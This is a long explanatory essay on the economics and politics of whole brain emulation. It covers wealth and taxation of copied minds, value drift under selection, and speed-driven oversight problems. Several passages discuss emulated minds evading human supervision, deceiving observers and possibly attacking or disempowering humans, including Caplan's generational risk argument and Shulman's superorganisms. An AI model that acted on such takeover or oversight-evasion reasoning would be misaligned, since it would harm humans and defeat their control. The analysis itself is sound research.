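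Reinvesting more would help only a little, because ordinary spending would cause very little of a lasting gap in wealth. If a retired man had $1 million that doubled every month when left alone, spending $10,000 a month would leave him permanently only about 1.4 percent poorer than spending nothing, because his fortune would soon be far larger than his bills. For his fortune to keep growing 10 percent more slowly, he would have to spend a tenth of his returns every month. After a year, that would be more than $120 million a month, which few people could manage to spend. Humans who lived modestly and reinvested the rest would keep nearly their whole share of wealth, as long as their investments did as well as everyone else's.

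Reason expects "wilier ems" (emulated minds) to outcompete human investors, with resources flowing towards the companies that ems control. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that owning most of today's capital doesn't guarantee owning tomorrow's, which might consist of minds, AI systems, computing power or things nobody can predict yet. Existing holdings might even be a disadvantage, since switching is costly and new kinds of business are hard for outsiders to understand. An English landowner in 1800 could keep every acre and still see his family's share of the nation's wealth shrink as other people built mills and railways.

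Beren doubts that anyone can own a share of a whole economy through an index fund, which is the usual suggestion for keeping humans influential. Today's index funds mostly hold shares in listed companies. A family of copies that paid for its own business out of its wages would have no reason to sell shares to outsiders, so even a human who owned the entire stock market would own none of that business.

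A limited supply of workers has also reduced the advantage of owning capital until now. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, gives the example that a third hammer is less useful than the first two because people have only two hands. When savers accumulate capital faster than there are workers to use it, returns fall, wages rise, and capital's share of income can shrink. If emulated minds could work through robots, investors could add workers along with hammers, and returns could stay high. Families who started with more wealth and reinvested it would then pull further ahead of other humans, while also competing with emulated minds.

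Critics dispute how far this would go. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Trammell and Patel rely on often unstated assumptions that are unlikely to hold. They forecast, among other things, that AI will help to "lock in a more stable world" in which wealth passes safely to descendants. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's share of income could fall from 60 to 30 percent much more easily than to zero. It could reach zero if capital became a perfect substitute for labour in every task. Albrecht's objection is therefore strong where machines are merely very good at most work, but weaker for emulated minds, which would be nearly perfect substitutes by design.

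### Taxing copies to pay people

James Hughes, a bioethicist, didn't think investments would be enough to protect people. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson found the passage in 2006 and replied on a mailing list for transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome human limits. Hanson and Hughes published the exchange that followed as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007).

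Hughes owned mutual funds but still felt that elites he couldn't hold to account were deciding his future. He wanted a basic income guarantee, which he considered more equal and universal than share ownership. If the economy began doubling every couple of weeks, he would also want governments to slow the change. He favoured limits on copying emulated minds because the right to reproduce competes with other rights, and because people who don't exist yet have no right to be created. He suggested a working week of at most 50 hours, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that every emulated mind spend at least 30 percent of its computing on its own enrichment.

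Hanson objected that Hughes was treating his forecast as a manifesto. Economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is the easiest to analyse, then ask what regulation would change. Hanson said he was open to redistribution but wanted to know who would pay whom. People in his scenario could be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied many times or few, which makes eight groups.

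The word "poor" is ambiguous too. Suppose a human gets $12,000 a year and needs $10,000 to stay alive, while an emulated mind earns $2 a year, needs $1 for its computer and has a million copies in its family. Which of them is poorer depends on whether one compares individual income, income relative to the cost of staying alive, or total family income.

| What one counts | Human | Emulated mind | Who is poorer |
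|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $12,000 | $2 | the emulated mind |
| Income of the copy family | $12,000 | $2 million | the human |
| Income compared with the cost of staying alive | 1.2 times | 2 times | the human |

Hanson leaned towards counting each copy separately, since copies would soon grow apart. But he thought the very poorest might be the emulated minds that a limit on copying would prevent from existing, and he was inclined to count them too. He also asked whether a human who refused to upload, when uploading would have let her live much more cheaply, had a weaker claim to help. Hughes agreed that she did. He compared her to a disabled person in the future who turned down a cure and still expected employers to make allowances, although he saw that calling such humans undeserving would be a political problem. Hughes was arguing for redistribution, so his agreement gives biological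 humans reason to worry.

In 1994 Hanson proposed that politicians tax uploads and copies instead of banning them, and give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose out. He noted that if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Hughes replied that he wanted money to move from rich to poor, whatever they were made of. He conceded that whether to treat a copy family as one very rich individual or a vast number of very poor ones was a serious problem, and he wondered about a legislature with a chamber for each view. The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate, added that a tax on rapid copying would favour minds that made few copies and invested heavily in each.

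The tax might not raise much at first. If a trillion copies earned $1 a year each, a 10 percent tax would give each of eight billion humans $12.50 a year. If the number of copies then doubled every month, the same tax would give each human $12,800 a year after ten months, but that larger payment depends on growth being that fast. Taxing the firms that lend to the copies and own their computers would spare the lowest earners, though it would also reduce the dividends that other humans live on.

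Hughes also wanted laws to raise the wages of emulated minds. Hanson doubted that any government could raise them to more than ten times the unregulated level, because people would be tempted to run hidden copies. In his example, running an emulated mind costs $1 a year and the law sets its wage at $100. An emulated mind wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year, while running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers. His copies wouldn't report him, so to stop him, inspectors would need access to every computer that could run such minds efficiently.

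Hughes answered that people also break laws against slavery and unsafe workplaces, and that the remedy is a more capable state. He admitted that he sped to work every day and had gotten only two tickets in ten years. Cheap trackers in cars could catch every speeding driver, and voters could then decide whether they really wanted the speed limit. Similar technology might make it affordable to detect hidden copies. Both men accepted that enforcement would have to be global.

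Even if Hanson was too pessimistic about enforcement, a higher legal wage for emulated minds would do little for human workers. He guessed that the unregulated wage might be $1 a year, so a tenfold increase would raise it to only $10. A cap on the number of copies could keep human wages up, but it would prevent most emulated minds from existing. Without a cap, humans who own no capital would need other people's money. Hanson remarked that people seem much less troubled by inequality between nations than by inequality within one, so emulated minds in distant cities might be less willing to help biological humans if they saw them as foreigners.

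### Whether institutions would still need people

Basic incomes and property rights both depend on a government willing to enforce them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A state that relies on taxes from work has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. It also needs civil servants, who can strike, and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies need employees, who can leave, and customers, who can shop elsewhere.

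If machines did the work, the state could collect its revenue from the companies that owned them. It would then lose little by neglecting schools and nothing from a strike. This could happen without any machine rebelling. Managers and ministers replace people one job at a time because machines are cheaper or better, and anyone who holds back falls behind a competitor. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another. For instance, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and a government that depends on those companies' taxes has a strong reason to listen.

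This would affect the retired shareholder as well as the nurse. His shares are valuable because a court would uphold his claim to the dividends, but the court is part of a state that no longer needs anything from him.

Caplan's argument about shareholders is one possible reply, since companies that humans still owned would have to serve them whether or not humans worked. This works only if the owners can supervise managers who think much faster than they do. Hanson gives another reply, in a passage that Caplan quotes, that workers today don't kill retirees and take their property, partly because everyone relies on the same laws and partly because workers have close ties to them. Pensioners do well in most democracies, although few of them work. But today's workers expect to be old one day, and Hanson concedes that emulated minds wouldn't expect to become human.

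People might also use machines to defend themselves. A loyal AI adviser could read every bill and company report for the nurse, tell her how to vote and organise others with the same interests. This would improve her position compared with today. But companies and ministries would have advisers too, probably better ones, and good advice would do little for her if nobody needed to bargain with her.

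Governments that live on oil have depended much less than others on their citizens' work, so their record is some evidence. Equatorial Guinea has earned billions from oil since the 1990s under a president who took power in 1979, and most of its people have remained poor. Norway found oil in 1969, stayed democratic and saved much of the money in a fund for the whole population. Political scientists still argue about whether oil makes governments less democratic. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive an oil windfall if they already exist when it arrives. But Norway is only a partial test, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and their government would be in serious trouble if they stopped.

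### Sharing out capital before wages fall

During the debate, Hughes asked whether Hanson meant giving mutual fund shares to everyone in rich and poor countries alike, and said he would welcome it. The formula for the nurse's savings gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose each of eight billion people needs enough capital to live on $10,000 a year. If returns matched an economy that doubled every month, each person would need $1,200, or about $10 trillion in total. At Hanson's cautious 45 percent a year, each would need about $22,000, or $178 trillion in total. At 5 percent, each would need $200,000, and the total of $1,600 trillion is far more than all the private wealth in the world.

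A gift of shares is therefore affordable only if growth is very fast. Caplan considers Hanson's picture of human life very bright, but he would be "amazed" if emulation even doubled the world's growth rate. If he is right about growth and returns don't greatly exceed it, only people who were already well off could live on their investments, and everyone else would need wages or continuing support.

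People can also lose shares that a government gives them. In 1992 Russia began handing its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers built up large holdings. A rule against selling would prevent this, as would a public fund that kept the shares and paid out the income.

Alaska has such a fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half because the state was short of money, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Residents had no shares to sell or vote, and the size of their payment has depended on state politics ever since.

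## Whether copied minds keep human values

The politicians who set Alaskans' state dividend at least live among the people who receive it. If emulated minds came to hold most political offices, biological humans' income would depend partly on what those minds cared about. An emulated nurse would start out caring about her living friends and family, but the minds that dominated the economy a few years later might be copies of quite different people.

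### Human motives in software

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, gives two reasons why emulated minds might be safer than other AI. They would probably start with human motives, and people have a lot of experience understanding one another, so they might notice when an emulated colleague was behaving oddly.

The charity doubts that the motives would last in software, and points out that people can be selfish and cruel to begin with. Caplan goes further and considers humanlike minds the more dangerous kind. On noticing odd behaviour, Hanson points out that we often catch liars by expressions they can't control, and that an upload might control its face much better.

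*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, argues that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than they could inside an emulation, and that they will have spent far more effort designing and testing the language model. This advantage might not last, since an emulation is also software and its owner could record every numerical value in it. Even then, knowing from experience what jealousy leads to wouldn't help anyone find it in a map of 86 billion neurons.

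Small errors in the emulation could also change its motives. To remain the same person for longer than a few minutes, an emulation needs rules for how its synapses change as it learns. Researchers can't yet measure these changes across hours or days in an intact brain, because imaging synapses in enough detail destroys the tissue. Antidepressants alter people's emotions and lack of sleep impairs their memory, so according to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble someone on long-term medication, and one with worse rules might be "effectively drunk or insane". Inherited motives are therefore a good safety argument only for very accurate emulations, and an afternoon's conversation wouldn't reveal a personality that drifted over months.

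### Who gets copied

A perfect emulation preserves only one person's values, but it doesn't affect which other people lenders and employers choose to copy. Hanson expected those choices to change the values of the whole population.

His argument starts with ordinary evolution. If children tend to inherit their parents' values, the values of people who have large families will spread. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century. Among biological humans, values take many generations to spread this way, and the world changes faster. Copied minds can multiply as fast as factories can build computers. Copying also passes on values more reliably, because a copy starts with exactly the values of the original, while a Hutterite's daughter may leave the church.

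As wages fell, the few people still willing to copy themselves would spread their values as well as their skills. Hanson thought the dominant values would soon be those of the handful of capable people who would do a given amount of work for the least money and who "value life even when life is hard".

Lenders would speed this up, because a bank that lends a copy the money for its computer wants to be repaid and would prefer borrowers who work hard, need little and adapt easily. It can look for such people from the start, without waiting for others to go bankrupt. Hanson also noted that investors could drug or even torture a copy, then restore its original state and try something else until they got a more willing worker. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

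He expected attitudes to death to change too. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 to create and has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000 in a venture. The family gains $1,000 on average, but nine copies in ten run out of money and lose their computers. Someone who thinks of this as dying will refuse, but someone else may think of it as being too drunk to remember a party, since she loses only her memories from after the copy was made. Her family can expect to make about $100,000 from a hundred such ventures, which pays for more copies who think as she does.

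The same family would have to be careful with its shared wealth. If it staked everything each year on an even chance of tripling its money or losing nine-tenths of it, the average return would be 55 percent, but one good year and one bad year would leave it with 30 percent of what it started with. Selection would therefore favour families that took big risks with individual copies and much smaller risks with their total wealth, which fits Hanson's brief remarks on risk.

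Hanson thought selection among emulated minds would favour whatever earned a family the highest long-term return, and he did not expect them to become as poor as possible. Families that made copies simply because they liked having more of themselves would be numerous at first, then fall behind in wealth and population. Selection could also favour some leisure. A lawyer would still take holidays if they made her work better afterwards, but not if she merely enjoyed them. He thought the wish for children might be the hardest to change. Emulated children would usually be a poor investment, since adults could also offer new perspectives and would cost much less.

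A small difference in growth is enough to change which values are common. Suppose Ada and Clara each have 1,000 copies. Ada's copies reinvest everything they can, and their number doubles every month. Clara's copies all play the piano, which slows the family's growth so that it completes only 95 percent of a doubling each month. After n months, the ratio of Adas to Claras is

R = 2^(0.05n)

After 20 months there are two Adas for every Clara, and after 200 months (nearly 17 years) there are 1,024, so pianists become rare even though no Clara has to give up music. The cost of the pianos grows with the family because every new Clara wants one, unlike a rich retired man's bills, which stay fixed.

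### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Nick Bostrom took this reasoning further in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He described two ways evolution might produce less and less valuable forms of life, contrary to the assumption that it tends to produce more valuable ones.

In one scenario, emulated minds hand over their mental work to specialised programs. An accountant might start by buying a better module for arithmetic, then one for judging clients and another for planning. Eventually her firm might consist only of modules trading with one another, with nothing resembling a person left. Bostrom thought such an economy could be very productive without anyone in it being conscious.

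In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but stop having fun. People may enjoy art, jokes and dancing partly because these once showed potential mates and allies how healthy and clever someone was. If emulated minds had easier ways to prove their quality, or no need to prove it, such pastimes would only slow them down. The most successful minds might then do nothing but dull, repetitive work. Bostrom presented both outcomes as possibilities and didn't claim either was likely.

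A single country could try to prevent this by subsidising pianists. But if the subsidy slowed its growth, countries without one would gradually outgrow it. Bostrom concluded that if competition favoured such minds, only a singleton could prevent this permanently. A singleton is his term for a single decision-making authority over the whole world, which could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a machine.

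A singleton could use a tax instead of a ban. In the example of the two families, a tax that slowed Ada's growth by 5 percent would keep her level with Clara. Hughes's proposal that emulated minds use some of their computing for their own enrichment has a similar aim. The danger is that a singleton with bad values would have no rivals to outgrow it.

### Doubts that selection would go so far

Selection might not have enough time to do all this. If the era of emulated minds lasted only two years, in line with Hanson's later forecast, monthly doubling would leave only 2.3 Adas for every Clara. Running the minds faster would change this only if it also made the families double faster, because the ratio depends on the number of doublings, not on how much time the minds experience. Larger differences would matter much sooner. If Clara refused to make any copies at the going wage, Ada would outnumber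 her a thousand to one in ten months. Hanson's argument therefore gives strong reason to expect willingness to work for low wages to spread, but much weaker reason to expect hobbies to disappear.

Exact copying would also leave little variation for selection to act on. Once copies of a few people filled the economy, nearly everyone would share those people's values and hobbies. Hanson accepted that further change would then depend on how far minds drifted with age or adapted to hardship. He expected copies to try hard to differ from one another, reasoning that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, but pairs of twins are only a loose guide to how a million copies would behave.

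Copied minds might keep values that take resources to satisfy by waiting to satisfy them. In "Why Might the Future Be Good?" (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that people who care about the distant future have as much reason to gather resources as people who care only about multiplying. The Claras could give up the piano for 17 years, grow as fast as the Adas and then build concert halls. But they would have to still want music by then, and whichever family first diverted resources from growth would start to fall behind. Unless the families could hold one another to an agreement, they would need something like Bostrom's singleton.

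Some emulated pianists could also earn a living by playing for biological humans, as long as those humans owned much of the wealth and liked live music. That would preserve music as a job, but it would do less for minds who wanted to play for fun without playing well.

### Who would be emulated first

If most of the selection happens at the start, it matters a great deal who is emulated first. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare that choice to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". They assume that an emulation would start with the original person's memories and values and would inevitably become superintelligent.

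They want volunteers from all over the world, aged 21 to 65, who are compassionate and have been happy with their lives for a long time. Candidates should care more about other people's welfare and thinking for themselves than about power or tradition. Social skills matter more than mathematical ability, because software can already do mathematics. People with significant brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence would be ineligible. The research staff and their families would also be ineligible, because they might feel pressured to volunteer. Applicants would first complete a series of deliberately tedious tests. The finalists would then live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, so the staff could see how they behaved when they weren't trying to impress.

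Sharing a house for a year seems a fairly weak test of an applicant. The winner gets a form of immortality, so an ambitious applicant might well act kindly for that long just to be chosen. The test also can't show how she would behave as a thousand fast copies with nobody able to stop her. Feygin and colleagues partly address this at the end of their paper, saying they would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers together in case one went rogue. But few people work in the field, so it could be hard to find a team without close ties to the project.

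Even if a committee made a good choice of the first person to copy, it might have no say over the second. If a compassionate, self-directed volunteer refused to be copied for subsistence pay, lenders would look for someone who would accept.

Hanson expected the first few dozen uploads to have a strong advantage if scanning a new brain cost much more than copying an existing upload, or if computers were already cheap enough to run the first ones very fast. They would have more experience than later uploads, and employers would know what to expect from them. Billions of their copies might then fill nearly every kind of job. He thought many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or heads are frozen after death in the hope of revival, because researchers might find it easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains.

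He argued that delaying uploads would make this inequality worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year, and that scanning a human brain would cost perhaps $4 billion with optimised equipment. At those prices, a scan costs as much as running a copy for about 11 years. If computing prices halved every two years for 20 years, running a copy would cost about $340,000 a year. A $4 billion scan would then cost as much as running a copy for nearly 12,000 years, so an employer who wanted another lawyer would copy an existing one.

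Scanning would presumably get cheaper too, though probably more slowly, because it involves slicing and staining real tissue. Hanson concluded that it might be fairer to speed up research on uploading, but that follows only if nobody uses the delay well. Governments could use it to agree, for example, that nobody may copy an emulation until a thousand people from many countries have been scanned. Feygin and colleagues also hope the first group will be diverse, partly because people may more easily accept an emulation that speaks their language and knows their customs.

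### Whether to speed up the research

80,000 Hours thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other AI is very dangerous and the research makes emulation much more likely to arrive first. Emulation would also give some warning, since researchers would almost certainly emulate worms before people. But the charity isn't sure speeding up emulation would be good overall. More capable AI might follow anyway, and society would then have to survive two dangerous transitions.

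Suppose the arrival of other AI carries a risk q of permanent catastrophe if it comes first. If emulation comes first instead, with a risk p of its own, and reduces the later risk from AI to r, the total risk is

p + (1 − p)r

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk from AI developed without emulation (q) is 20 percent and the risk from emulation itself (p) is 10 percent. Emulation then makes the world safer only if the risk from the AI that follows it (r) is below about 11 percent, so emulated minds would have to nearly halve the danger from AI.

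Some opponents of the research accept that a faithful emulated person would be a great help, but expect the work to speed up other AI long before it produces one. A trustworthy emulation needs nearly everything that makes a person decent, including the brain's wiring, its learning rules and the drives behind affection and shame. A company that wants more capable AI might need only one of these, such as the way the cortex learns, and could use ordinary machine learning for the rest. The result might be very capable but not much like a person. 80,000 Hours cites Bostrom's view, in *Superintelligence* (2014), that AI which borrows from the brain without fully copying it is less safe than other kinds.

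Mind emulation would be difficult to develop in secret, since it would probably take many scientists many years. Researchers would also be tempted to use machine learning to fill gaps in their data. Each gap filled this way could make the emulation work better but also make it less certain that the emulation had the original person's values.

Supporters of brain mapping reply that a map would reveal much more about motives than about learning. A map is a snapshot, so it shows little of how the cortex changes, and neuroscientists have already published much about the cortex. They know much less about the many small groups of cells deeper in the brain that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion. If a map helped researchers understand those cells, they might be able to build AI with kinder motives even if nobody finished an emulation. This is a good defence of mapping, but it doesn't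 cover projects that aim to reproduce how a brain learns, as a full emulation eventually must.

Others reply that AI is advancing so fast without help from neuroscience that emulation research would hardly speed it up. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That estimate deserves some caution because it comes from an appendix written mostly by the AI model Claude. Opponents can answer that if an emulated person could do something important that AI systems couldn't, the research would probably expose that ability to AI companies first. Supporters then have to argue that an emulation is valuable for its character, which would be harder to extract than a learning rule.

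The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues against large investments for a different reason, which is that emulation will probably arrive too late to help. It quotes an optimistic estimate by Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey of the field, that a first human brain emulation could be built by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, though Schons says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo predicts artificial general intelligence within 20 years, and probably within ten. It estimates that emulation would then take at least another six months, and more likely over a year, even with superintelligent help.

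On this view, emulations could make the arrival of AI safer only if governments paused other AI development while researchers finished the work. If the pause has a chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and extra money saves Δ months, the chance that the money makes the difference is about

hΔ × e^(−hT)

This is highest, at Δ/(eT), when h is 1/T. The author assumes that T is 12 and that spending $100 million in advance would save 0.3 months, which gives at most 0.9 percent, and settles on 0.3 percent as more realistic. The author also guesses that there is a 1 percent chance that emulations are useful and governments agree to a pause, and that having emulations in time would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a risk reduction of about three in a million for $100 million. If the chance of both useful emulations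 and a pause were 10 percent, the result would be ten times higher.

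## Speed, coordinated copies and the use of force

A pause in AI development would give governments some months to decide what to do about emulated minds. Once those minds were running, governments could have much less time, because human officials would deliberate far more slowly than the emulated minds could think. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson treats as typical, an emulated mind would live through eleven months while its human supervisor slept for eight hours. A four-year term of office would last 4,000 years for the emulated mind. If emulated citizens wanted an election every four years of their own time, human voters would have to go to the polls every 35 hours.

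### Supervising and bargaining with a faster mind

Supervision gets harder mainly because there is too much to read. Suppose an emulated accountant works without a break at 1,000 times human speed, and a human supervisor reads the accounts as fast as an ordinary accountant could produce them. In a 40-hour week she gets through one part in 4,200. If the accountant is stealing, and the theft leaves traces in k separate places, her chance of seeing at least one trace is

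1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

where s is the share she reads. With 100 traces the chance is about 2.4 percent, and it takes about 2,900 traces to give her an even chance.

She could leave the checking to software or to other emulated accountants, but she would have to trust them. If she controls the computer, she can also pause the emulated accountant. The accountant would not notice, but if the pause lasted from five in the evening until nine the next morning, the firm would lose nearly two years of the accountant's work. A competitor that let its emulations run overnight would gain an advantage.

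Speed is less clearly an advantage in bargaining, since a fast mind has longer to prepare but also longer to wait. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two people take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and both lose by delay. If a human bargains with an emulated mind and the offers follow each other quickly, her share is

rₑ / (rₕ + rₑ)

where rₕ and rₑ are the yearly rates at which the human and the emulated mind discount the future. Suppose she owns land that an emulated developer wants to lease. If both discount at 5 percent per calendar year, they split the gain equally. If the developer instead discounts at 5 percent per year of its own time, that comes to 5,000 percent per calendar year, and she gets 99.9 percent.

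The developer could avoid this by pausing itself until her answer arrived. Waiting would be no more of a burden to it than to her, and it would still have had years to study the lease and her past dealings. Hanson also expected market interest rates to rise with the speed of uploads once fast uploads could accumulate wealth in proportion to that speed. Delay would then be expensive for anyone with money to invest, including the landowner.

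Whoever owns the computer can also slow down the mind running on it. According to Gizmodo, Anders Sandberg has asked whether an emulation should have a right to live in real time, so that it can deal properly with the non-digital world. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed would experience less than nine hours a year and could lose a lawsuit before it had time to respond.

### What fast minds would still have to wait for

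In 1994 Hanson expected speed to be worth little at first, because people had tuned most physical processes to ordinary human speeds and most of an upload's colleagues would still be human. For example, builders usually allow concrete 28 days to reach its rated strength. An emulated site manager running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that wait as 77 years. By Amdahl's law, such waits limit how much a faster manager can speed up the whole job.

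Hanson doubted that employers would pay for much faster hardware for so little benefit. The cost may matter less than he thought, because an employer could pause an emulated site manager and rent out the computer while the concrete set, but the building still wouldn't be finished much sooner.

This protection for human colleagues would weaken as uploads took over more of the workforce. Whole communities of uploads could then run at the same fast speed, and a human working with them would slow everyone else down.

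Fast minds would also have reason to live close together. Hanson noted that communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger to them. A signal takes at least 0.13 seconds to travel halfway round the world and back, which would feel like more than two minutes to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. Two such minds would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to hear a reply within a tenth of a second of their own time. Hanson thought billions of uploads could live in a single high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling.

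Physical force also operates in calendar time. If a missile takes half an hour to reach its target, a mind at this speed has the equivalent of three weeks to think about it, but no extra interceptors. Fast minds could plan a war far more thoroughly than their opponents, but they would still need factories to make the weapons.

### Caplan's argument from subjective generations

Caplan's fear of humanlike minds rests partly on their speed. In his review for Econlib (2016), he argues that even if each generation of emulated minds were very unlikely to attack humans, humans would live alongside a great many generations. If each has a risk p, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack in n generations is

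P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of an attack is 0.1 percent per generation, the probability P of an attack within 1,000 generations is about 63 percent. At 1,000 times human speed, 1,000 generations of 25 subjective years each would take 25 calendar years, so someone aged 40 at the start would have a fair chance of living to see an attack.

Caplan puts the chance at 0.5 percent per generation and around 40 percent per calendar year. These figures imply about 100 generations a year, so at 1,000 times human speed each generation would last only ten subjective years. If generations lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40 in a calendar year, and the annual chance would be 18 percent. The cumulative chance would still pass 60 percent within five years.

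Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks people would choose docile minds to copy. Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, a column about a debate between him and Hanson in October 2016, reports that he compared this to breeding dogs from wolves and asked why anyone would clone people who wanted to kill them. A mind with no wish to rebel adds no risk, however many generations pass. He is therefore arguing against Hanson, who expects emulated minds to stay recognisably human.

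Hanson replied that he had offered humans "a reasonable hope" of surviving as the retirees of the new world, and few guarantees. Caplan responded by asking whether the argument about generations was wrong and, if so, why. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that Hanson, at the debate, gave a 30 percent chance that emulated minds would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented under the post that he had meant at most 30 percent. With 40 generations in the year, that upper limit works out to about 0.9 percent per generation, nearly twice the risk in Caplan's example. The two men seem to disagree more about whether anyone would build an economy out of humanlike minds than about how dangerous such minds would be.

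### Are the generations independent?

Caplan's calculation assumes that each generation's outcome is independent of the earlier ones. But whatever kept the peace for the first 50 generations, such as a good constitution or a lack of weapons, would probably still be there in the next.

Suppose the two sides have a 10 percent chance of starting on terms that carry a 1 percent risk of attack in every generation, and a 90 percent chance of starting on terms that carry no risk. The average risk in the first generation is again 0.1 percent. But over 1,000 generations, the chance of an attack is only 10 percent, rather than 63 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that the terms would never lead to one. A long peace would then be evidence that the terms were safe.

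The risk could also rise over time. In a shorter assessment for Econlib, Caplan argues that emulated minds would develop a separate identity and social networks within a few of their own generations. The Creators column quotes him as conceding that "residual gratitude" might last for the first five generations. If the risk started at 0.1 percent per generation and rose by 0.1 percentage points each generation, the chance of an attack in a calendar year of 40 generations would be 56 percent. If the risk stayed at 0.1 percent, the chance would be 4 percent.

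It isn't obvious what would count as a generation of emulated minds. Human generations matter because the people who made a promise die and their grandchildren never made it. An emulated mind needn't die of old age, and an employer could keep starting new copies from a version saved in its first week, when its memories of human life were still fresh. The copies could do thousands of subjective years of work in total without any of them being more than a few months removed from the original human. But if the copies never changed, the partnership would depend entirely on what that person was like.

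A docile emulated mind may still be dangerous to some people, because it has to obey somebody. A million emulated soldiers who never questioned an order would be harmless to their commander but could be extremely dangerous to her neighbours. Caplan's argument shows how biological humans as a group might keep control of emulated minds, but a human who owns none has much less reason to feel safe.

### Would integration keep the peace?

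Hanson had given part of an answer in 1994, when he asked why short people don't rise up one night and kill all the tall people. They could plausibly win if they coordinated, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore advised against banishing uploads to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. He wanted them to live and work among ordinary people and to borrow and lend through the same institutions.

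A difference in speed could undo much of this integration without anyone intending it. Suppose a biological human and an emulated friend have lunch for an hour every Saturday. If the friend runs at 1,000 times human speed, she experiences 19 years between lunches, and each lunch lasts six weeks for her. She could slow down for the meal, but she would miss six weeks of life at home. She could also send a slow copy of herself every week. That copy might stay a loyal friend, while the fast copies who ran the economy hardly knew the human existed.

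The difference in speed would also strain shared institutions. A one-year lawsuit would take up 1,000 years of life for a litigant running at 1,000 times human speed, so fast minds would want their own courts. Communication delays would also draw them into compact cities, so they could easily become the kind of separate group that Hanson thought most likely to fight.

A difference in speed would weaken friendship between humans and emulated minds more than it would weaken the emulated minds' fear of being robbed next. Hanson's comparison of biological humans with retirees also covers retired emulated minds, who would own property and do little work, so a precedent for robbing retirees would threaten them too. If humans and emulated minds recorded their property in the same register, emulated owners would have another reason to stop anyone from erasing the human entries. But the line between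 biological and emulated is much sharper than the line between short and tall, so a majority could rob humans under a rule that plainly exempted everyone else.

Living side by side doesn't always prevent killing, even among people who think at the same speed. Before the Rwandan genocide of 1994, Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language, lived in the same villages and often married each other. But their identity cards recorded their group, and killers at roadblocks used the cards to pick victims. Integration probably does reduce the risk of revolt, but it would do so more if the law gave officials no reason to record who was biological.

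### Shulman's superorganisms

Copies might coordinate far better than any group of humans can, without needing friendship or a common register. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's shared aims.

The argument starts with productivity, which varies over the day and drops to zero during sleep. An emulated translator could save her state regularly and find out when she did her best work. Whenever a short job came in, a copy started from her best saved state could do it, and the group could then delete that copy and give the computer to a fresh one. If she translates 600 words in her best hour but averages 200 an hour over the whole day, including sleep, the same computer would do three times the work. Shulman thought the gain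 might be severalfold for any job that takes less than about an hour. For longer jobs, a copy could first learn the background, and the group could save a new state from that point.

Superorganisms could also experiment on themselves. They could teach a subject to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as templates for the next round and delete the rest. They could alter the emulation software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of these alterations to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to improve them. Each failed copy would occupy a computer until someone deleted it, so a group whose members objected to deletion couldn't run many experiments.

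The same methods would produce trustworthy workers. Before relying on a saved state, the group could give copies of it psychological tests, put them in staged situations and inspect the software directly. Every new copy would start with the loyalties found in testing. Experience might change those loyalties, so each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before its values could change much.

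Few people today would agree to any of this, but Shulman's argument requires only a few who would. Some people already believe that psychological continuity is what matters in survival and that a copy can provide it. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she dies. Others might fear deletion but accept it for a cause. Shulman reasons that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could take over her projects.

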